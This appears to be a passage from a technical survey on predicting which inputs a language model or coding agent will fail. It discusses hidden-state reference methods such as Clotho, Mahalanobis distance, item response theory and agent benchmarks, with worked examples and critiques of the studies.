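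Even this doesn't prove that the models lack individual self-knowledge. Averaging many estimates cancels some of their errors, so the average can beat each model's own estimate even if every model has some information about itself. A more direct test would check whether adding the subject model's estimate to the consensus improves the prediction.

Moran and Whiting ran a related test on pairs of models. They checked whether a model that expected to solve a question was more likely to succeed than one that did not expect to. They measured this with a rank correlation, which would be 0 if differences in confidence were unrelated to differences in success. The correlation was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. These small correlations came mainly from pairs in which one model was more accurate overall, and they disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar accuracy.

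The MATH benchmark was the exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained among models of similar accuracy. But the correlation was statistically significant only when a reasoning model was paired with one without reasoning training. In many of these cases, the reasoning model had solved the problem before giving its estimate.

The pair test is good evidence against large differences in self-knowledge, but it could miss small ones. Each model gave a single yes or no when asked whether it could succeed, so a model that would have put its chance at 60% and another that would have put it at 95% may both have answered yes. Asking for a percentage might have produced more informative estimates.

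The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues cannot fill this gap. They used 271 exercises that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models, to give every model the same 50% chance of success. On these exercises, a model that recognizes what is hard for language models in general would do as well as one with perfect knowledge of itself. The remaining 676 exercises, on which the models' results differed, would have been a better test of self-knowledge.

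A model's hidden states may contain information specific to that model that its stated estimate leaves out. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own hidden states suggests this. An estimate of difficulty shared across models can still be useful for ranking inputs for one model, but it is less useful for choosing between two models of similar accuracy because it gives both nearly the same ranking.

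## Comparing an input with labelled reference inputs

A reference-based predictor compares the hidden state of a new input with the hidden states of inputs that the subject model has passed. If the new hidden state lies far from all of them, the input gets a high failure score. This predictor requires only examples of passes, whereas a supervised probe also requires examples of failures.

The method assumes that a model is more likely to fail inputs that differ from those it passes. Yoon and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on a spelling correction task. They projected the hidden states onto the main directions in which the passing inputs vary, and found that failing inputs tended to lie outside the region where the passing inputs clustered. When they took the directions from a different task, sorting news articles by topic, the separation between passes and failures was less than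 half as strong. The references therefore need to come from the same task as the new inputs.

### Measuring surprise

Kim and colleagues measured the surprise of an image by how rare its activations were among those of the training images. They used *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every training activation. The density *p* at any point is the average height of the bumps there, and surprise is its negative logarithm:

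surprise(x) = −log p(h(x))

Here *h(x)* is the vector of activations for input *x*. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Taking the logarithm does not affect ROC-AUC.

Kernel density estimation is slow because it compares each new input with every training activation. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, needed something faster for a Hyundai network that labels every pixel of a road image. They summarised the training activations by their mean μ and their covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. They then calculated the *Mahalanobis distance* of each new activation vector from the mean:

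D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose each hidden state consisted of two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the mean only in the first number, by 10, has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An input that differs only in the second number, by 5, has a distance of 5, so it is more unusual even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

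If the references form a single bell-shaped cluster, surprise equals D²/2 plus a constant. The two scores then have the same ROC-AUC.

Surprise had a mixed record before researchers applied it to language models. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, noted that other methods outperformed surprise in studies that used it as a baseline, including studies on choosing which inputs to test first. They also pointed out that results depend heavily on the choice of layer. In one earlier experiment on detecting unusual images, the ROC-AUC was 0.99 with the best layer and 0.82 with another layer of the same network.

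### One cluster or several

The Mahalanobis distance can be misleading if the passing inputs form several clusters. A *Gaussian mixture model* deals with this by adding up several bell-shaped distributions, called components:

p(h) = w₁N₁(h) + w₂N₂(h) + … + w_K N_K(h)

Each N is a bell-shaped density with its own mean and covariance matrix, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose each hidden state were a single number. Of the passing references, 80% lie around 0 and 20% lie around 10, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. Together, these references have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.1. The table shows scores for three new inputs. The model passes the two that lie inside a cluster.

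| Hidden state | Result | Mahalanobis distance | Surprise under the two-component mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 5 | fail | 0.73 | 13.4 |
| 10 | pass | 1.94 | 2.5 |

The Mahalanobis distance is largest for the input at 10, even though a fifth of the passing references lie around it. The input at 5 gets a low score because it is close to the overall mean, even though almost no references are nearby. Only one of the two failure-pass pairs is in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5. The mixture puts both pairs in the right order, so its ROC-AUC is 1.

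Yoon and colleagues found this happening on a task of repairing broken JSON, a common data file format. Llama passed most of the inputs in one outlying cluster, but the Mahalanobis distance marked most of them as likely failures because they were far from the main cluster. On the spelling task, the inputs formed one large cluster with passes towards one side and failures towards the other, and the Mahalanobis distance worked well.

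### How Clotho works

Yoon and colleagues presented Clotho, a method based on Gaussian mixtures, at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. It ranks the unlabelled inputs that a developer plans to insert into one prompt template.

1. The developer writes about ten inputs that the model usually passes. These form the first reference set.
2. The model processes every input in the collection without answering, and the program records the hidden state of the last prompt token two-thirds of the way through the layers.
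3. The program compresses the hidden states with *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. It starts with 10 dimensions.
4. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the passing references, starting with five components.
5. It selects ten new inputs. The model answers each of them ten times, and a person or an answer key grades the answers. An input passes if more than five answers are correct.
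6. The program adds the graded inputs to the reference set and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the set contains 500 inputs. It then ranks all the remaining inputs by surprise.

Compression is necessary because a few hundred inputs are too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for thousands of dimensions. In each round, the program also tries ten more and ten fewer dimensions, and keeps the number that gives the best rank correlation with the observed pass rates in cross-validation on the reference set. It removes a component from the mixture if a few components dominate, and adds one if many are in use.

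Half of each batch consists of inputs that could belong to more than one component. In the two-cluster example, the input at 5 would probably be one of them. The ambiguity is about which cluster an input belongs to, not directly about whether the model will pass it. For the other half, the program repeatedly picks the input that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among the references and the inputs already picked. This helps it find clusters that the first ten inputs missed.

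Averaged over tasks and models, this combination raised the rank correlation with the pass rate by about 16% over random selection, but by less than 3% over selecting by distance alone. For Mistral, selecting by distance alone was about 10% better than the combination. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Mistral's many failures left its passing inputs in small, scattered clusters, which made the ambiguity measure less reliable.

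### Results on eight tasks

The researchers tested Clotho with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks of 6,000 to 20,518 inputs each, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. The comparison method used the Mahalanobis distance from a randomly chosen reference set. Each table cell gives the ROC-AUC of Clotho, then that of the Mahalanobis distance, on inputs outside the reference set.

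| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD-ADD: add up the odd numbers in a list | 0.714 / 0.609 | 0.790 / 0.609 | 0.883 / 0.823 |
| GH-TYPO: fix typos from GitHub | 0.737 / 0.756 | 0.731 / 0.754 | 0.587 / 0.575 |
| JSON-FIX: repair broken JSON | 0.764 / 0.642 | 0.690 / 0.583 | 0.793 / 0.702 |
| MODEL-EX: find model names in abstracts | 0.696 / 0.595 | 0.758 / 0.684 | 0.788 / 0.702 |
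| POS-TAG: label parts of speech | 0.648 / 0.568 | 0.601 / 0.516 | 0.571 / 0.508 |
| SPELL-CHK: correct misspelled words | 0.869 / 0.871 | 0.748 / 0.776 | 0.649 / 0.663 |
| SYN-BUG: find syntax errors in code | 0.905 / 0.836 | 0.714 / 0.593 | 0.717 / 0.679 |
| TOPIC-CLS: sort news by topic | 0.640 / 0.588 | 0.618 / 0.557 | 0.580 / 0.539 |

Clotho's ROC-AUC averages 0.716 and the Mahalanobis distance's averages 0.655. Clotho is ahead in 19 of the 24 combinations. The other five all involve the two tasks about spelling and typos, where its largest deficit is 0.028. Each ROC-AUC was computed on a single task with a single prompt template, so neither method could score higher by identifying which benchmark an input came from. An average of 0.716 is therefore more impressive here than it would be on a mixture of benchmarks.

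Clotho's results vary widely, however, from 0.905 on SYN-BUG with Gemma to 0.571 on POS-TAG with Mistral.

Yoon and colleagues write that both scores separate passes from failures with statistical significance for all tasks and models. Their results contain one exception, the Mahalanobis distance on POS-TAG with Mistral (0.508, *p* = 0.21). With Llama on the same task, a ROC-AUC of 0.516 is significant (*p* = 0.018) but barely better than chance. The task has more than 15,000 inputs, so even a score unrelated to failure would usually have a ROC-AUC within about 0.01 of 0.5. A significance test can therefore detect a difference too small to be useful.

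The gap between 0.716 and 0.655 reflects both Clotho's mixture and its more careful choice of references. A third method in the experiment helps separate the two effects. It uses random references and a mixture fixed at five components and ten dimensions. With 500 references, the average rank correlation between the scores and the observed pass rates is 0.26 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.30 for this simple mixture and 0.37 for Clotho. So more than half of Clotho's improvement over the Mahalanobis distance comes from choosing the references and adjusting the mixture. The simple mixture still beats Clotho on TOPIC-CLS with all three models, and on POS-TAG with Gemma and Llama.

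A developer may not need all 500 labels. With 100 references, Clotho's average rank correlation is already 0.33. On MODEL-EX with Gemma, the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.38 as the reference set grows from 100 to 500.

### Counting the failures at the top

*Failure@N* is the number of real failures among the *N* inputs with the highest failure scores. Averaged over all tasks and models, failure@100 is about 80 for Clotho, compared with 73 for the Mahalanobis distance and 39 for a random order.

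Failure@N can favour a different predictor from ROC-AUC. On ODD-ADD with Gemma, Clotho has a much higher ROC-AUC than the Mahalanobis distance (0.714 against 0.609), but its top 500 inputs contain fewer failures on average (455 against 477). About 5,500 inputs remain after the references are set aside, and Gemma fails roughly 2,200 of them, so fewer than a quarter of the failures can fit in the top 500. Most of the pairs that determine ROC-AUC therefore involve inputs ranked below the top 500. Working backwards from the published figures gives a ROC-AUC among those 5,000 inputs of about 0.65 for Clotho and about 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance, which means the Mahalanobis distance finds one group of failures very well but ranks the remaining inputs only about as well as chance.

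The same ROC-AUC can also go with very different results at the top.

| Task and model | Score | ROC-AUC | Failures in the top 100 | Failures in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD-ADD, Gemma | Mahalanobis | 0.609 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| ODD-ADD, Llama | Mahalanobis | 0.609 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| POS-TAG, Mistral | Mahalanobis | 0.508 | 91.5 | 28.0 |
| POS-TAG, Mistral | Clotho | 0.571 | 86.6 | 28.0 |

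On ODD-ADD, the Mahalanobis distance has a ROC-AUC of 0.609 for both Gemma and Llama, but its top 100 inputs all fail for Gemma, while for Llama they contain fewer failures than a random selection. On POS-TAG with Mistral, more than 90 of its top 100 inputs fail, even though its ROC-AUC is 0.508, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Someone choosing a predictor by ROC-AUC alone would have rejected it there, despite it being very good at finding a first batch of failures.

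Failure@N depends on the failure rate, so it is only informative when compared with the result of random selection. On ODD-ADD with Mistral, Clotho finds 99.9 failures in the top 100, but random selection finds 91.4 because Mistral fails nearly every input.

The failure rate also limits the share of all failures that a short list of the highest-scoring inputs can contain. If a model fails half of its inputs, the top 10% can contain at most 20% of the failures, even with a perfect predictor. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used supervised probes to predict failures on corrupted prompts. Across five models, the average ROC-AUC ranged only from 0.749 to 0.797, but the share of failures in the top 10% ranged from 16% to 33%.

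### Using an open model to predict a closed one

Clotho can't use the hidden states of commercial models, so Yoon and colleagues tested whether scores from the three open models also predict the failures of Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They kept each open model's reference set, including its pass and fail labels, and ran each commercial model on 2,000 inputs only to check the predictions.

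On average, the closed model failed on 42.5 of the top 100 inputs, compared with 18.7 in a random order. This is a large gain for a method that had no information about the closed model, and it suggests that much of what Clotho measures is difficulty that language models share. That fits the results of Ashuach and colleagues, who compared hidden states between open models.

An open model's scores do not always transfer to a closed model. GPT-4o mini fails only about 3% of the JSON-FIX inputs, so a random selection of 500 contains about 15 failures. The top 500 by Mistral's scores contain 8, while the top 500 by Llama's scores contain 26. For Gemini on the same task, the top 500 by Mistral's scores contain 10 failures, compared with 16 in a random selection. Of the 72 combinations of task, open model and closed model, these two with Mistral are the only ones in which the top 500 contain fewer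 failures than a random selection.

Other combinations bring no benefit. On ODD-ADD, ranking inputs by Gemma's scores raises the number of Claude failures in the top 500 from 70 to 166, but the number of GPT-4o mini failures stays at 103, the same as in a random order. Ranking by Llama's scores raises that number to 242. A developer cannot tell in advance which open model will work best, so grading a small sample of the closed model's answers first would be sensible.

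The experiment also doesn't test the same mixture fitted to ordinary text embeddings, an obvious baseline. When the model being predicted is closed, the open model's hidden state only describes the text, as a text embedding does. Comparing the two would show whether using a language model's hidden states improves the predictions.

### Comparison with measures that use the output

Yoon and colleagues also compared Clotho with measures that need the model's answers. These results are rank correlations with the pass rate over ten runs, so they can't be compared directly with the ROC-AUC figures. The table shows the correlations averaged over the eight tasks. *Hidden-state variance* measures how much the hidden state at the end of the answer varies across ten answers to the same input. *Token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens as it writes.

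| Measure | Answers needed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Hidden-state variance | ten | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | ten | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Token entropy | one | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Token probability | one | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Clotho does better on average than both measures that need only one answer. With Gemma, it also beats the measures that need ten. With Llama, however, hidden-state variance is far ahead and has the highest correlation on six of the eight tasks. Hidden-state variance is also the best measure on five tasks with Mistral. The paper describes Clotho as comparable to output-based measures, which is fair for Gemma but generous for Llama.

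The main exception is the SYN-BUG task, where the correlations of the output-based measures range from −0.17 to 0.22, while Clotho's range from 0.33 to 0.70. The output-based measures may do poorly here because the models often make the same mistake every time. Their answers then agree, and measures based on variation miss the failure.

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of measure complement each other. They took inputs that Llama failed at least eight times out of ten and checked which ones Clotho, hidden-state variance or token entropy placed in the top quarter of scores. On each of the four tasks they show, the three measures together caught at least 56% of these failures. Three unrelated random rankings would together catch 58%, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The result for ODD-ADD is more convincing, because 22% of the failures were caught only by Clotho, compared with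 about 14% expected by chance.

Output-based uncertainty measures are also an inconsistent standard for comparison. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of them on four datasets with three older open models. The measures were often only weakly related to unsupported answers, and the best ones changed with the task and the model.

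A stricter test is to predict which versions of one problem a model will fail. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 versions of each of 300 mathematics, finance and engineering problems by changing details such as names and numbers. It then measured Mahalanobis distances from about 200 versions of the same problem that the model had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the dataset, when the distance used the hidden states of the answers, and 0.54 to 0.57 when it used only the input.

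The input score in *LPDS* averages the vectors with which the tokens enter the model, before any layer has combined information from different tokens, so its result does not show that Clotho would fail the same test. It does show that such a simple average is a weak predictor when the inputs are versions of the same problem. Mondorf and colleagues still used the score when searching for versions that a model fails. It let them discard most candidates with little computation and generate answers only for the rest.

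### References or a trained classifier?

Yoon and colleagues did not compare Clotho with a supervised probe, which is the most important missing comparison. Clotho's 500 labels include failures, but its mixture is fitted only to the passes. Mistral passes so few of the ODD-ADD inputs that most of the labels there may go unused. A logistic regression on the same hidden states and labels would use all of them. Without that comparison, the results do not show whether modelling the passes is better than learning the difference between passes and failures.

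Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared the two approaches on a different kind of failure, unsafe answers to risky prompts. They first ran two small models five times on each of 5,694 prompts. They then ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer, using only text features and the results on other prompts. Finally, they ran the models another 150 times to see which of the ranked prompts would produce an unsafe answer. This is not a pure forecast, because the ranking covers only prompts that had already passed five runs, but all the methods had the same labels.

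The table shows how many times more of these hidden failures each method found than random selection, when it could pick 10% of the prompts.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
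| XGBoost | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Comparing a prompt with its labelled neighbours works almost as well as XGBoost and better than logistic regression. The results of both neighbour methods fall within XGBoost's confidence intervals, which are 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma. However, the neighbour methods use failing references, while Clotho fits its mixture only to passing ones. The result therefore supports comparison with labelled inputs in general, but not Clotho's decision to model only the passes.

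Yoon and colleagues also did not control for simple properties of the input, such as its length. Prompt length had some predictive value in Di Cicco's experiment on programming problems, and it could matter just as much for lists of numbers or JSON files. The only label-free baseline they tested was the average log probability that the model assigns to the input's tokens. They expected more probable inputs to pass more often, and they report no meaningful correlation. But the correlation is −0.434 on ODD-ADD with Mistral, where Clotho's is 0.432, and −0.430 on MODEL-EX with Llama, where Clotho's is 0.505. A developer with a few labels could notice that the ranking is backwards and reverse it. This much simpler score would then do about as well as Clotho on the first task and somewhat worse on the second.

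The Clotho experiments use only small models. The open ones have at most 9 billion parameters, and the closed ones are their developers' cheaper versions. Yoon and colleagues did not test reasoning models and warn that the hidden states of such models may be organised differently. A reasoning model can also write thousands of tokens before it answers, so whether it passes may depend more on information that the hidden state at the last prompt token does not yet contain.

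## Separating the difficulty of an input from the ability of a model

Item response theory explains each pass or fail with two numbers, the ability of the subject model and the difficulty of the input. Psychologists developed it for human exams, where candidates who answer different questions still need comparable scores. A predictor based on the theory learns from the results of many models on the same inputs, so one model's failures can help predict another's. Most of the predictors described so far learn from only one subject model's results.

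The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model. It gives subject model *i* an ability θᵢ and input *j* a difficulty bⱼ:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

ADeLe's formula uses the same curve but has a language model rate the demands of each input, whereas here both difficulty and ability come from records of passes and failures. A model has a 50% chance of passing an input whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance of passing depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0.

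The table shows the chance of a pass for three imaginary models and four inputs.

| Subject model | Input 1 (difficulty −2) | Input 2 (difficulty 0) | Input 3 (difficulty 1) | Input 4 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ability −1) | 73% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Medium (ability 0) | 88% | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Large (ability 2) | 98% | 88% | 73% | 27% |

The percentages fall from left to right in every row, so the inputs rank in the same order for all three models. A higher ability raises every percentage in the row without changing that order. The ROC-AUC for any one model therefore depends only on the difficulties. Ability still affects the predicted probabilities and the comparison between models.

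The percentages also rise from top to bottom in every column, so the large model always has the best chance of passing. The formula gives a probability of only 1.3% that the small model passes input 1 and the large one fails it. It cannot represent a large model that reliably fails an input that weaker models pass.

### Models that break the common order

Two such models appear in the results that Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, which cover 1,348 models on the 5,761 problems of BIG-Bench Hard. One of the benchmark's tasks consists of 250 yes-or-no puzzles about liars. A model called BgGPT passed all 122 puzzles whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their totals are almost equal, so a one-parameter model fitted to this task would give them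 nearly the same chance of passing each puzzle. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, but the records contain only passes and failures, not the answers themselves.

A less extreme pair, one based on Microsoft's Phi-3 and one on DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 passes over the whole benchmark, but on 2,158 problems one passed and the other failed. This alone is weak evidence, because two models with an independent 56% chance of passing each problem would disagree on about 2,800. The stronger evidence is that the better model depended on the type of task. The Phi model passed 92% of the problems about adjective order but 22% of those about geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model passed 56% of both.

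A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each input a *discrimination* aⱼ, which controls how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Discrimination allows models to rank inputs differently. Suppose two inputs both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of passing the first and a 62% chance of passing the second. For a model with an ability of −1, the chances are 12% and 38%, so the order reverses. The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, for inputs that a model can guess. In both versions the stronger model has the better chance on every input, so neither version can represent BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma.

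### Several abilities

Giving each model several abilities removes this restriction. With two abilities, such as logic and recall of facts, each input has a weight for each:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logic weight × logic ability + recall weight × recall ability − difficulty))

Suppose model A has a logic ability of 2 and a recall ability of −1, and model B has a logic ability of −1 and a recall ability of 2. On a pure logic puzzle with a difficulty of 0, A has an 88% chance of passing and B has a 27% chance. On a pure recall question of the same difficulty, the chances are swapped.

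For an input that needs both skills equally, the sum is 1 for either model, so each has a 73% chance of passing. Strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, which is often unrealistic. For example, good logic cannot replace a missing formula. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a model is likely to pass only if it has mastered every skill the input requires.

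Luo and colleagues represented models and inputs as points on a map and lowered the predicted chance of a pass as the distance between them grew. They tested this on 100 of the models by hiding some of the results. Adding the map improved the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105, even though the comparison predictor already allowed for each model's tendency to do better on particular answers. But every model and input with hidden results also had visible ones.

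### Scoring an input that no model has attempted

Standard item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a new input, because it needs other models' results on that input. A few results give only a rough estimate. If three of ten models with an ability of 0 pass an input, the best estimate of its difficulty is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. With 200 such models and the same pass rate, the standard error would be 0.15, but running 200 models on an input to find out whether one of them will pass it would defeat the purpose of predicting.

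Designers of human exams have the same problem. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, a study from the language-learning company Duolingo, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) note that a new question often needs hundreds of responses before it can count towards a score. They address this by predicting the question's difficulty and discrimination from its content, such as the length of a word and how common it is.

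The number of questions limits how much such a predictor can learn, however many people answered them. For one type of vocabulary question, Sharpnack and Lo had 468,000 training responses but only 468 training questions. Adding text embeddings made the predictions worse, because the predictor overfitted to those few questions. Attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions directly from their text have also had limited success, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). These studies concern difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for language models.

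Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, applied the remedy to language models. They used results from 172 models on 22 datasets with 217,268 questions in total. They call the method *amortised* because the cost of learning to predict difficulty is paid once and then shared by all future questions. It works as follows:

1. Llama-3-8B converts each question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
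2. A linear formula multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a predicted difficulty.
3. In the *E step*, the program calculates how probable each recorded pass or failure is at the predicted difficulty. The abilities are still unknown, so it averages over a bell curve of possible abilities.
4. In the *M step*, it changes the weights to make the recorded results as probable as possible.
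5. It repeats the two steps until the weights settle.

The standard method uses the same two steps but adjusts a separate difficulty for each question in the M step. The amortised method adjusts one set of weights for all questions, so it can also calculate the difficulty of a question that no model has answered. Once the difficulties are known, the program estimates a model's ability from its results on any selection of questions.

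Truong and colleagues first tested the standard method by hiding 20% of the individual results. With one ability per model, the ROC-AUC on the hidden results averaged 0.83 across the datasets. Giving each model a separate ability for every dataset raised it to 0.87. Other models' results on the same questions were available in both cases, so these figures don't measure prediction for new inputs. Adding discrimination or guessing parameters did not help, probably because there were too few models to estimate them well.

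In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The ROC-AUC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a forecast that gives every question the model's average score. The 0.78 comes from the difficulty estimates for the questions, which again relied on recorded results.

The evidence for the amortised method is a plot comparing its ROC-AUC with the standard method's on each dataset. The two were close on both training and test data, so predicting difficulty from the text lost little accuracy. But the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the plot does not show how well the method works on a new kind of task.

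Truong and colleagues also predicted a model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it. For models and questions left out of the fitting, this gave a ROC-AUC of 0.82. Many developers do not publish this amount, which limits the method's use for commercial models.

### Predicting the results of coding agents

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to coding agents. An agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and lets it work in many steps. Prediction could save more money here than for short questions, since evaluating one agent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average.

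They used published results from four benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix real problems reported in Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro contains harder tasks of the same kind from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on the command line. In GSO, an agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved, without breaking it.

Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' results, then fitted a linear regression to predict that difficulty from features of the task. Some features come from an embedding of the task description and the reference solution. The others are 15 ratings, most by Claude Opus 4.6, of properties such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how complex the correct change is. For three of the ratings, GPT-5.4 explored the *repository*, the project's collection of files.

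An agent's ability is the sum of two numbers, one for its language model and one for its scaffold:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty))

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated ability of 3.33 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent has −0.46, for a total of 2.87. The average task difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.91 on GSO. For a task of average difficulty, the formula gives this agent a 98% chance of passing on SWE-bench Verified and a 49% chance on GSO.

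Splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part lets Ge and colleagues combine benchmarks that have few agents in common, because the same models and scaffolds often appear in different pairings. When they hid individual results and predicted them, the split lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.005 at most, compared with estimating a separate ability for every agent. Many of the scaffold estimates are unreliable, though, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data.

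The table shows the ROC-AUC in three tests. The *oracle* is the same kind of formula fitted to all the results, including those it is supposed to predict, so its ROC-AUC is an upper limit for this approach and not a forecast.

| Test | Naive baseline | Predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
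| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| New agents, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| New agents, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For every new task, the baseline predicts an agent's chance of passing as its average success rate on the training tasks. Because this prediction is the same for every task, its ROC-AUC for any single agent would be 0.50. The baseline reaches 0.66 to 0.73 because the reported ROC-AUC pools the results of all agents, and a pass by a strong agent usually gets a higher score than a failure by a weak one. Pooling also raises the predictor's ROC-AUC, which therefore overstates how well the predictor ranks tasks for one agent.

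The results for new agents are the highest, but this test is also the easiest. Other agents had already attempted every task, and Ge and colleagues excluded any agent whose model or scaffold was missing from the training data. A "new agent" is therefore a new pairing of a familiar model with a familiar scaffold, so the test does not show how accurate the predictions would be for a newly released model. The test covers only two benchmarks because the other two use the same scaffold for every model.

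The prediction for a new pairing can also shorten its evaluation. For 30 such agents on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average before the agent had attempted any task. With an error of that size, a true 50% chance of passing would be predicted as 31% or 69%. Without the prediction, an evaluator needed about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, starting with a prediction no longer made a difference.

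To see how well the predictor handles a new benchmark, Ge and colleagues trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth. It clearly beat the baseline but stayed far below the oracle, and they recommend treating the difficulties it predicts as rough first estimates. The table gives results for the ratings alone. Adding the embeddings lowered ROC-AUC to 0.674 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.719 on GSO, although the combination had been best or nearly best for new tasks. In the ADeLe experiments, too, a predictor based on ratings transferred to new benchmarks better than one trained directly on the text.

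### What a live request lacks

Many of the task features exist only because the tasks belong to a benchmark, whose designers have a reference solution and tests that check the agent's work. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug has no reference solution and usually has no tests for the fix.

Ge and colleagues added the sources of information one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table shows the ROC-AUC on new tasks when the predictor uses only the ratings.

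| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The second row is the closest to live use. It keeps about 60% of the full predictor's gain over the naive baseline on SWE-bench Verified and more than 80% on SWE-bench Pro. It keeps none on GSO, where it scores 0.713 against the baseline's 0.718. A reference solution may matter more on GSO because the description shows what to speed up but not how hard it is to find a faster method.

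On Terminal-Bench, the task description seems almost enough, but the prompt for rating its tasks also included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which a real request wouldn't have.

These differences are not a problem for benchmark designers, the main users Ge and colleagues have in mind. A designer has the solution and the tests, and wants to know how hard a task is without paying to run many agents on it. The figures in the first two rows are more relevant to someone who wants to screen live requests.

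### Do several abilities rank inputs better?

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single ability with 35 mathematical ones: 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability, and 13 thinking skills, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers then estimated all 35 abilities for each of 41 models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

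For a new question, the method subtracts a difficulty from each ability the question requires. A small neural network turns the results into a chance of a pass, and a higher ability can never lower that chance. The difficulty of a new question is unknown, so the researchers set it to 0.5 for every new question and fixed the discrimination at 1. If a model has an ability of 0.8 in polynomials and 0.4 in probability, a polynomial question contributes 0.3 and a probability question −0.1. For a given model, two new questions with the same labels always get the same score, even if one is much harder.

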